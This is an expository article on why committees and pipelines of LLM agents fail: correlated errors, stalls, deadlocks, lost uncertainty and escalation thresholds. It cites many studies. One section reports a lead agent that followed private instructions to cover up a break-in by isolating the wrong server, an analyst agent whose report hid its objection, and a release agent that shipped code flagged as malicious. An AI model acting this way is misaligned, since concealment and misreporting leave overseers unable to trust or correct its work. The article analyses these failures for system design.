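A simpler measure uses the errors themselves. Record each agent's answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the average correlation between two agents' records. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* gives the variance of the share of agents that are right as

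p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For m independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0, the committee is equivalent to n independent votes, and if r is 1, it is equivalent to one. As n grows, m approaches 1/r.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an error correlation, r, of 0.70 among copies of Llama 3.1 8B that bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Increasing the group from 5 to 40 agents did not improve accuracy, which stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. The copies could see the market price, which may have influenced their bets, but copies of the same model that answered separately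 still had an r of 0.59.

For agents that are right 80% of the time, a hidden-score correlation ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation r of only about 0.37. Using ρ in the formula for the effective number of votes gives an upper limit of 1.7 for any committee, instead of the correct 2.7. Using r in the formula for a large majority gives an error rate of 8.3%, instead of the correct 13.9%. The two correlations are easy to confuse because Begin and colleagues write ρ for the correlation between errors.

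The effective number also can't replace a direct measurement of the committee's accuracy. In the example with easy and hard clauses, where agents were right 90% or 70% of the time, r is 0.0625 if both kinds are equally common. Under the formula, no committee can then be worth more than 16 independent votes, but the majority vote of a large committee would be right nearly every time.

Using different companies' models raises the effective number of votes, but not by much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent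 judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed.

Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. But even on the clearer questions, where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions that people found similarly difficult, the average correlation between models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so ambiguity that makes people disagree doesn't explain most of the overlap.

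### Panels that do worse than their best member

A vote can do better than the average agent and still do worse than the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, almost ten points above the average model. But four models did better than the vote, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

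Weak models don't fully explain this. If the 15 models had made independent errors, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be somewhat too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, because agreement on those is automatic.

For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model found the correct answer. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the panel collectively knows the answer but that no rule can extract it without outside help. The 98.4% figure is weak support for this, because it may reflect little more than the size of the panel. With four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include the correct answer 98.7% of the time.

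Kohli's panel also failed to clearly beat its best member:

| Benchmark | Majority of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (best explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (better of two answers) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

These comparisons slightly favour the single model, because the researchers picked the best one using the same questions on which they compared it with the vote. A company has to choose its model beforehand, and to do that well it would need a test set of its own clauses. Without one, a vote protects it from choosing one of the weakest models.

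Newer models and a different kind of judge show a similar overlap in errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no reasoning. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors in grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. The expected rate was 50.3% if the judges' errors were independent. Combining the judges into a jury never gave a statistically significant improvement over the best single judge.

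In this experiment too, some of the errors are open to dispute. Of the 72 errors on texts that several people had rated, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed. The models might share a reasonable interpretation of the grading criteria that differs from the average human one. Either way, agreement between the models doesn't show that people would agree with the grade.

### When repeated samples agree

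Instead of assembling different models, a developer can ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This method, called self-consistency, helps when the model makes occasional slips, but not when it usually gives the same wrong answer. If a model calls a certain invalid clause valid 90% of the time, ten samples will include about nine votes for "valid", and a hundred will include about ninety. More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers "valid", but they don't show whether that answer is right.

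Numerical estimates make it possible to separate the two kinds of error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 downloadable models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. Each model answered each question about 350 times. The expected squared error of an average of N answers is

μ² + A + B / N.

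Here μ is the model's overall bias, A measures how much its average error varies from question to question, and B measures how much its answers to the same question vary. Only the last term shrinks as N grows. For the typical model, A made up about 91% of A + B, so averaging could reduce only a small part of the error.

The typical error of a team of 30 samples was only 1.7% lower than that of a single sample. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. On any given question, the samples behaved like independent draws centred on the wrong number, so they weren't influencing one another. Three rounds of discussion reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. A developer who took close agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become much more confident without good reason.

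More random sampling makes the agents differ more. Begin and colleagues tried four temperatures with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Temperature | Error correlation r | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 71.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 69.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 69.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 61.9% |

The agents' errors were least correlated when accuracy was lowest, because a high temperature also adds errors. Different errors help a vote only if the agents remain accurate enough for the correct answer to win.

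Part of the similarity comes from training. Begin and colleagues compared the model Tulu 3 before and after preference optimization, a stage that trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. At the 70-billion-parameter size, this stage raised the error correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so skipping it to get more varied votes would probably not be worthwhile.

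### Giving unusual reasoning more weight

If agents repeat each other, a voting rule could give more weight to those that reason differently. Patel (2026) tried this in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, using three copies of Qwen2.5-14B in the roles of a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. A separate program converted each agent's reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Patel compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

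On 100 school mathematics problems, the average similarity was 0.888. The effective rank, which measures how many distinct directions the three vectors cover on a scale from 1 to 3, averaged 2.17. The roles apparently changed the reasoning very little. But similar reasoning doesn't imply correlated errors, since three correct solutions to the same problem will also look alike. The similarity also depends on the conversion program, and a different one gave 0.908.

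Patel's rule gives each agent a weight proportional to 1 minus its average similarity to the other two. With three agents, these weights can never overturn a 2–1 majority. If agents 1 and 2 agree against agent 3, and s₁₂ is the similarity between the first two, then

w₁ + w₂ − w₃ = 1 − s₁₂.

A cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the majority's combined weight is never smaller than the dissenter's. The weights can decide a vote only when all three agents give different answers, and then the agent with the most unusual reasoning gets the most weight.

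The method nevertheless scored 87% in its first run, compared with 84% for a vote among five ordinary samples. If the gain was real, it probably came from another step, in which the agents read excerpts of each other's reasoning and answered again. But when Patel repeated the experiment on the same questions, both methods scored 85%. Individual methods' scores shifted by one to three points between the runs, so the original advantage was no larger than run-to-run noise.

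More established weighting methods didn't solve the problem either. Kohli gave more accurate judges more weight and also tried an algorithm that estimates each judge's error patterns without knowing the answers. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. A method based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one benchmark but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

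Assigning roles reduced the error correlation in Begin and colleagues' experiment. The correlation (r) was 0.44 among ten agents with distinct roles, such as sceptic and domain expert, and 0.60 among ten identical agents. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

### One vote per model family

Developers can also try to limit the influence of related models. Suppose three models from one family call a clause valid and two models from two other families call it invalid. An ordinary vote returns "valid" by 3–2. If each family has one vote, the verdict is "invalid" by 2–1.

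*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. The average correlation between models' scores on individual questions was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Five of the 17 models were from the Qwen2.5-VL family, so the mistakes they shared had a large influence on an ordinary vote.

The basic method first combined the votes within each family and then held a vote among the families, giving more accurate families more weight. On the VQAv2 benchmark, it helped most on the 2.5% of questions where the best model had been right but the majority had outvoted it, recovering 26% of them. But it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the questions where the best model and the majority had both been right, which made up almost half of the total. The two effects roughly cancelled, and the basic method scored about 0.1 points below the ordinary weighted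 vote overall.

A version that gave the stronger families even more influence gained 0.49 points on VQAv2 but lost 0.60 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. The Qwen2.5 models were especially good at that task, while two other models were right less than half the time, so limiting the largest family's votes removed good information as well as repetition. Bugaud suggests that family voting helps when families differ greatly in size, errors are more correlated within families than across them, and every family is right more than half the time.

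A milder version, which reduced the weight of large families without weighting all families equally, gained 0.17, 0.21 and 0.31 points on the three benchmarks. These gains are statistically significant, but the gain on VQAv2 is only about 34 of 20,001 questions. Bugaud's significance tests resampled the questions while keeping the models' answers fixed, so they don't show whether the gains would recur if the models were run again. A classifier trained to choose among the candidate answers gained more, between 0.61 and 2.45 points, but it needs training questions with known answers.

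Model family is also an unreliable guide to which models make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was 0.44 between the two OpenAI models and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. After accounting for ability and subject, Li and Hai found no clear link between family and hidden-score correlation on bad proposals. A company that wants agents that make different mistakes therefore has to test them on cases with known answers. Kohli's estimates of the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 such questions.

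## How do stalls and errors travel through a pipeline?

Each stage of a pipeline produces only one answer, so other agents can't outvote a wrong one as they might in a committee. If the company splits its contract work into stages, one agent might identify the governing law, a second interpret the clause under that law, and a third draft the advice. If the first agent picks the wrong country's law, the other two will rely on it, even if their own work is careful, unless one of them checks the choice.

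Extra agents therefore make a majority vote more reliable and a pipeline less reliable. If three agents are each right 97% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 99.7% of the time. A pipeline of three such agents is right 91.3% of the time if its result is right only when all of them are.

### Ten stages that are each right 97% of the time

Suppose a pipeline has ten stages. Each stage has a 97% chance of working correctly, a 1% chance of making an unnoticed error and a 2% chance of stalling. A stall ends the run, and no later stage corrects an error. The run finishes correctly with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, and avoids stalling with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The difference, about 8%, is the share of runs that finish with a wrong result.

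The company could get rid of the stalls by forcing every stage to answer. If half the forced answers are right, each stage is right 98% of the time and wrong 2%.

| Outcome | Stages can stall | Every stage must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes right | 73.7% | 81.7% |
| Finishes wrong | 8.0% | 18.3% |
| Stalls | 18.3% | 0% |
| Error rate among finished runs | 9.7% | 18.3% |

Accuracy rises by eight points, but more than half of the stalls, which the company could see, become wrong results that look like correct ones. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong result does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a stall.

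Checks have the opposite effect, turning some wrong results into stalls. Suppose a check after each stage catches half of the new errors, stops the run when it finds one, and never stops correct work. Wrong results fall from 8.0% to 3.9% of runs, and stalls rise from 18.3% to 22.4%. The share of runs that finish right stays at 73.7%, because stopping a run doesn't repair it. That share rises only if an agent redoes the faulty work.

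### Agents that wait for each other

A deadlock occurs when agents wait for each other in a circle, so none of them can finish. This can't happen between the stages of a one-way pipeline, because each stage waits only for earlier ones. It becomes possible when later stages can send questions back, or when several agents need the same files. Suppose one agent has locked the contract and can't finish editing it without the price list, while another has locked the price list and needs the contract. Neither agent can finish and release its file.

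Operating-systems textbooks give four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock:

- **Mutual exclusion:** only one agent at a time can use a resource.
- **Hold and wait:** an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- **No preemption:** nobody can take a resource away from the agent holding it.
- **Circular wait:** each agent in a circle waits for something the next one holds.

A program can look for circular waits by building a wait-for graph, which has an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs. In the example, each agent has an arrow to the other. If every resource has a single holder, a loop in the graph means a deadlock, and the program can break it by making one agent give up its lock.

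A timeout, which requires no graph, makes any agent that has waited for, say, ten minutes release its lock and try again. But it may interrupt an agent that is waiting for a slow agent rather than a blocked one, and two agents that release and retry at the same moment can block each other again.

Making agents request resources in a fixed order prevents the deadlock. If every agent must lock the contract before the price list, no agent can hold the price list while waiting for the contract. With more resources, the designer numbers them and lets each agent request only resources with higher numbers than those it already holds. A circle of waiting agents is then impossible, because the numbers would have to rise at every step around the circle and still return to the first one.

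These remedies work for files and tools, but not for agents that need each other's conclusions, like the earlier pair that got stuck on the governing law. One of them has to proceed on an assumption, such as "if French law applies". This ends the stall, but if the next message leaves out the "if", the pipeline may contain a hidden error.

### Deadlock rates in language models

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measures deadlocks with a puzzle that Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. A run lasts up to 30 steps, and at each step an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds or wait. If all five grab the left fork at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

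| Model | Deadlock rate, all act at once | Meals per step, all act at once | Deadlock rate, agents take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 0.455 | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 0.437 | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.146 | 0% |
| Random actions | 13.3% | 0.303 | 0% |

Random actions had the lowest rate, probably because copies of one model with the same prompt tend to make the same move. Each rate comes from only 20 or 30 runs, so GPT-5.2 may be no worse than random actions.

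These rates include more than true deadlocks. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count a run if the agents block each other at any step, even if an agent could release its fork at the next one. They also count runs in which some agent hasn't eaten enough by the last step. Claude's 60% rate when taking turns came largely from agents that kept choosing to wait. Grok's groups had nearly three times GPT-5.2's deadlock rate but ate almost as many meals per step, so a high rate doesn't always mean little got done.

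Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest deadlock rate, had no deadlocks in 20 runs with either of two small changes to the prompt. One told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. The other told agents to sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing a fork. Three rounds of messages before each action also brought the rate to zero, but a single round left it at 86.7%, presumably because agents that announced conflicting plans had no chance to revise them.

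The instruction about left and right works for the same reason as a fixed order. The agents block each other completely only if they all hold the fork on the same side, which can't happen if they follow the rule. But the prompt can't guarantee that they will follow it. In the version with three rounds of messages, agents took the action they had announced only 76.2% of the time. A designer who needs certainty should have the program enforce the order.

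Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether a group deadlocks. The protocol's effect is well supported, but ruling out capability goes too far. They tested the prompts and message rounds with Gemini held fixed, and under identical rules the five models ranged from 25% to 90%.

### Busy agents that make no progress

Agents in a deadlock have stopped, but agents can also stay active indefinitely without making progress. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* analyses more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation, had its own documents and tools, and could reach the others only by message. Some agents kept asking colleagues for information after hearing that it was unavailable. In teams that grew over time, these repeated requests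 sometimes spread into loops involving the whole team, which then never submitted its work.

The paper calls some of these cases deadlocks, but the usual remedies for deadlock would miss them because no agent holds a lock and each new message resets an inactivity timer. A limit on repeated requests or total messages would catch them.

Time limits keep agents from waiting forever, but they can also lead agents to submit incomplete work. In these runs, an agent waiting for a reply received a notice when its time was up. Lead agents often responded by submitting their work while a request was still open, and they did so more often in larger teams. In one legal task, the lead waited four times and then filed a memo on market shares. The specialist that held the expert report was itself waiting for a colleague, and its assessment never reached the lead. The memo still scored 0.95 out of 1, which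 barely reflected the missing assessment.

### Where failed runs stop

In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) examined how far agents got before they failed. They gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 18 customer-service tasks under three arrangements. In the first, the agent had all the tools it needed. In the second, it had to work through one helper that held them all. In the third, six helpers each held some of the tools and information. The helpers had names such as Aster and Boreal, didn't announce what they could do and never referred the agent to one another.

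| Outcome (216 runs each) | Own tools | One helper | Six helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 180 | 160 | 98 |
| Failed without trying to act | 10 | 27 | 94 |
| Acted but failed | 26 | 29 | 24 |

Dividing the tools among six helpers caused many more runs to end without action, while the number that acted and failed hardly changed. No run reached the turn limit, so the agents in the middle row ended the task themselves. Among runs that either succeeded or acted and failed, the share that failed was 13% when the agent had its own tools and 20% with six helpers, because fewer runs got as far as acting.

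The 94 runs stopped at different points. In 12, the agent never contacted anyone who had a missing fact. In 72, it contacted the right source but didn't get everything it needed. In the other 10, it had the necessary facts but took no action.

The 72 cases don't show whether the agent asked a poor question or the helper gave a poor answer. GPT-5.5 played the helpers, with its extra reasoning turned off. The setup is also harsher than most workplaces, where people who can't help usually suggest someone who can.

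Newer models did better mainly because they obtained the information more often. With six helpers, GPT-5.2 failed to obtain it in 37 of 54 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 10. Both models rarely took wrong actions, but GPT-5.2 did so in 4 runs and succeeded in only 7, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 and succeeded in 35.

The legal and business tasks in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* contain examples of all three stopping points, and show how a gap can turn into a false statement:

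- **Never requested:** a lead agent wrote that it hadn't reviewed an expert report because nobody had provided it. Another agent on its contact list held the report, but the lead had contacted no one. The work scored 0.75.
- **Requested but not obtained:** an agent that needed a recent football result asked a colleague with web access. The colleague's browsing tool failed, so it replied that it couldn't look anything up, and the task failed. In another run, an agent with the same access got the result through a command-line request.
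- **Obtained but not used:** a coordinator received a legal approval that limited price rises on renewal to 7%. It never passed the approval to the agent that recorded the decision.

A reader of the first memo would probably ask the client for the report, even though one message to a colleague would have been enough to get it. In the paper, lead agents mostly contacted colleagues when the task named the documents those colleagues held. A contact list alone was rarely enough. Telling each stage who holds which documents therefore looks like an easy way to prevent both the stall and the false "not provided".

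### How doubt disappears at a handover

A stage can also pass on information without passing on how uncertain it is. Suppose the company's first agent is 80% sure that no consumer statute overrides the clause, and writes "no overriding statute". The second agent takes this as given, finds a 95% chance that the clause is valid, and the advice reports 95%. If the statute would make the clause invalid, the correct figure is

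P(valid) = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.76.

Neither agent miscalculated. The 95% is correct if the assumption passed to the second agent is true, but the company doesn't know that the advice depends on it.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* offers a possible real example. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 events from the prediction market Polymarket, without web search, using five ways of organising agents. One was a pipeline, in which a research stage fed an analysis stage, which fed a forecasting stage. One question was whether the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, would win by more than 7.5 points. The market put the chance at about 50%, as did the other four set-ups, which had no information to justify another figure. The pipeline put it at 25%, and the Bills did win by more than 7.5 points.

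The researchers argue that once the first two stages have written any analysis, the last one has to commit. But the last stage was free to answer 50%. It may instead have treated the earlier analysis as evidence, even though that analysis contained almost none. Telling the forecaster how little the research stage had found would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment didn't test this.

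The case is also a poor guide to pipelines in general, because the researchers chose it as one of the three with the largest disagreements. Across all the questions, the pipeline had the best average Brier score, at 0.153 compared with 0.159 to 0.181 for the other set-ups, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On a question about the oil price, the pipeline gave the actual outcome an 85% chance, compared with 12% to 58% from the other set-ups.

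The pipeline did worst on sports, but was only 0.012 behind the best set-ups. Answering 25% instead of 50% on the Bills question added about 0.018 to its sports average, more than the whole gap. A pipeline that commits to a forecast can therefore do well overall. But a user who sees "25%" can't tell whether it came from strong evidence or almost none.

Agents sometimes pass these limits on. In one legal task in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a specialist began its reply with a note that it had only one email to work from, and listed the documents it didn't have. The next agent could see what the answer was based on. A designer could require every stage to include such a note, with its sources, its assumptions and anything it couldn't check. But the note helps only if later stages read it and pass it on.

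### Finding an error without the authority to correct it

An agent may discover an error and still be unable to stop it. In a security exercise from the same collection, three agents responded to a break-in. The lead, which had private instructions to cover it up, isolated the server vpn-gw-1. An analyst had a record showing that the attack had run on vpn-gw-2, so it pointed out the conflict and asked the lead to isolate the right server. The lead replied that it couldn't authorise the change and told the analyst to note the disagreement in its own report.

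The analyst did so, but entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the isolated server. The entry may be literally true, since the lead had isolated that server. But a program that reads only that field would find two matching reports and no sign of the objection. The attacker's server stayed connected.

More accurate agents wouldn't have helped, because an agent in the group already had the right answer. The analyst needed either the authority to isolate a server itself or a way to reach someone above the lead. Similarly, in a software-release exercise, a security agent marked a package as malicious, but the agent in charge of the release shipped the code anyway. A blocking message has little effect if the program lets the next stage ignore it.

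The analyst caught the error because it had its own evidence. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* reports that no agent in any run checked another agent's factual claim against a source. The study's partly automated labelling may have missed exceptions, but a designer who wants a claim checked should build the check into the process.

An unchecked claim can also cause a stall. In a dispute over a $428 order, the buyer reported that the carrier had delivered the parcel to the wrong address, while the seller said the postcode matched the order. The platform's agent noticed that the buyer's and seller's tracking numbers differed, so its rules prevented it from paying the seller. But it accepted the seller's claim about the postcode without checking it, so the rules also prevented a refund, and the agent put the money on hold. The seller's filed record showed a different postcode from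 the one on the order. If the agent had checked that record, it could have refunded the buyer.

### When separate checks stop a bad plan

Agents with their own knowledge can stop an error if they can object before a plan becomes final. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, had three agents divide ten jobs among themselves. Each agent knew its own limits on time and other resources, but only part of what the group shared. They could discuss proposals for up to six rounds before a leader made the final decision. For comparison, a single agent received all the information and produced a plan in one step.

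In one kitchen task, the single agent calculated that three jobs would take a worker 7 units of time when only 6 were available. It marked the assignment as not OK, but still gave the worker all three jobs in its final answer. When the group handled the same task, the worker rejected a proposal that exceeded its limits, the leader rejected one that overloaded the other worker, and neither proposal became final.

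The single agent had also found the error, but nothing stopped it from ignoring its own finding. In the group, the agent responsible for the check could object, and the leader took such limits into account. The security exercise had no leader who did this.

The groups could also reject good plans. When groups of GPT-5.1 agents had a mathematical solver for this kind of task, the solver's last plans averaged 96.7% of the best possible score. The agents never adopted any of these plans exactly, and their own plans averaged 76.1%.

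Across all the job-sharing tasks, four models had these average scores without the solver, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Model | One agent, full information | Group, divided information | Group, full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 53.5 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 49.7 | 55.0 |

Groups with full information did best with every model, so discussion seems to help once the agents know the same facts. Dividing the information lowered the two strongest models' scores more than discussion raised them. In two other settings, where the task was to plan a menu, the single agent scored higher than a pair of agents for each of the seven models Wang and colleagues tested.

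The comparison doesn't show whether separate agents are necessary. The single agent had one attempt, while the groups had several rounds to spot a mistake. Some of the benefit might come from checking the plan again, which one agent could do alone. A program that added up each worker's hours before accepting a plan would also have caught the kitchen error.

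## When should a group decline to decide and hand the case to a person?

A group of agents should hand a case to a person when the expected harm from a wrong verdict is greater than the burden of asking. This is easy to calculate if the company knows how likely the group is to be right, but it usually doesn't. The person can also be wrong.

### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

Let p be the probability that the group's answer is right. If c_W is the cost of a wrong verdict and c_U is the cost of an undecided case, here one that goes to a lawyer, then acting costs (1 − p) × c_W on average and escalating costs c_U. The group should act when the first amount is smaller, which means

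p > 1 − c_U / c_W.

If the lawyer charges €200 and a wrong verdict costs €2,000, the group should decide the case itself only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong verdict costs €400, the threshold falls to 50%. If a wrong verdict costs less than €200, the company should never pay the lawyer.

Mistakes in opposite directions often have different costs. Suppose the company loses €2,000 if it relies on an invalid clause, but only €400 if it needlessly rewrites a valid one. It should then accept "valid" if the probability that the clause is valid is above 90%, accept "invalid" if that probability is below 50%, and call the lawyer if it is in between.

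The rule so far treats the lawyer as infallible. If the lawyer is wrong on a share e of the escalated clauses, escalating costs the fee plus e × c_W, and the rule becomes

p > 1 − e − fee / c_W.

If the lawyer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold in the €2,000 case falls from 90% to 85%. The lawyer's error rate, e, has to be measured on escalated clauses, which are probably harder than the lawyer's usual work.

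### Why stated probabilities need checking

The company can't simply use the agents' own probabilities as p, because the rule needs calibrated probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

The debates that Wang and colleagues ran among three models show that stated probabilities can be about right across subjects overall but much too high in one of them. When the agents reached a unanimous final verdict and gave it an average probability of at least 95%, the published rates imply that the verdict was right about 95% of the time across all eight subjects. The figure was about 98% in mathematics but only 82% in law. A company that requires a 90% chance of being right would act on the law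 verdicts and lose an average of about €365 on each, when the lawyer would have cost €200.

The usual way to correct stated confidence is to collect cases with known answers and record how often the agents were right at each confidence level. The company would then treat "at least 95%" on a law question as 82% and hand the case to a person. It needs a separate record for each kind of question, with enough cases in each. The law figure comes from about 104 verdicts, so its margin of error is roughly seven points either way.

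To be useful, an agent's probabilities must be calibrated and must also differ between the clauses it gets right and those it gets wrong. An agent that is right about 80% of clauses and always answers "80% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 90% the company would send every clause to the lawyer.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities, calibrated or not, into a list of plausible answers. Wang and colleagues apply it at the end of a debate. Suppose a clause can be valid, partly valid or invalid, and the company has 19 old clauses with known answers. The company wants the list to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, so the permitted miss rate, α, is 10%.

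1. **Average.** The three agents debate each old clause and give a probability for every answer. The program averages these probabilities, giving each agent equal weight.
2. **Score.** For each old clause, the program calculates 1 minus the average probability of the correct answer. The score is close to 0 if the group favoured the correct answer and close to 1 if it nearly ruled that answer out.
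3. **Set a threshold.** The program sorts the n scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9, or the 18th of 19. Suppose this score is 0.70.
4. **List the plausible answers.** For a new clause, the list contains every answer with a score of at most 0.70, which means an average probability of at least 30%.
5. **Act or escalate.** If the list holds one answer, the group returns it. If it holds several, the clause goes to a person together with the list. An empty list also sends the clause to a person, as a sign that something unusual has happened.

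For one new clause, the agents might give these probabilities:

| | Valid | Valid in part | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Agent 2 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Agent 3 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% |

A majority vote would return "valid", but the conformal list contains both "valid" and "invalid", so the clause goes to the lawyer. The method can also stop a unanimous verdict. If all three agents put "valid" at 60% and "invalid" at 35%, they would all vote "valid", but both answers would stay on the list.

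The guarantee follows from how the scores are ranked. If the new clause is drawn in the same way as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 20. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is therefore at least 18 in 20, and in those cases the correct answer is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are bad, though bad probabilities make the lists longer.

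### How many wrong verdicts the method catches

Wang and colleagues tested the method with α at 5%. It flagged 81.9% of the 586 wrong unanimous verdicts by listing more than one answer, but it also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 correct ones. The error rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Subject | Wrong verdicts flagged | Correct verdicts flagged | Error rate, all unanimous verdicts | Error rate, verdicts not flagged |
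|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 32.0% | 22% |
| Psychology | 91.2% | 43.3% | 17.4% | 3.2% |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% | 18.1% | 4.3% |
| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% | 11.3% | 2.7% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| Economics | 62.0% | 26.5% | 12.1% | 6.7% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| All | 81.9% | 31.9% | 14.6% | 4.3% |

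Overall, flagging about 1,575 cases, or 39% of the unanimous verdicts, cuts the error rate by more than two thirds. If the person who receives them is always right, flagging is worthwhile when a wrong verdict costs more than about 3.3 times as much as an escalation. Above about 23 times, even the unflagged verdicts are too risky on average, and the company should escalate everything.

The method did almost nothing useful in two subjects, though the totals don't show this. In law, it flagged nearly every verdict, right or wrong. It left only 18 unanimous verdicts unflagged, and four of those were wrong. The agents' probabilities evidently contained little information about which legal answers were correct, and changing the threshold can't add any.

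Mathematics has the opposite problem, and the method let through 31 of the 35 wrong verdicts. The agents were already right about 95% of the time, so listing a single answer was enough to meet the 95% target. The method worked as specified, since the user asked for a 5% miss rate and got one. But a user who relied on the figure "81.9% of wrong verdicts flagged" when applying the method to calculations would be badly misled.

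A stricter guarantee doesn't help much. With α at 1%, the average list in law held 9.2 of the ten options, and no law question ever reached a single answer. Across all subjects, the share of questions that reached a single answer at some point in the debate fell from about 63% to 22%.

Debate contributes to this because agents grow more certain even when they are wrong, and then assign almost no probability to the correct answer. A 1% miss rate requires a threshold loose enough to include the correct answer in nearly all of these cases, so almost any answer qualifies.

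### A plain threshold does nearly as well

Wang and colleagues also tried a much simpler rule that needs no old cases. The group acts on its top answer if that answer's average probability is at least 95%, and otherwise escalates the case to a person. The rule escalated 79.4% of the wrong unanimous verdicts and 26.8% of the correct ones. About 4.6% of the remaining unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with 4.3% under conformal prediction.

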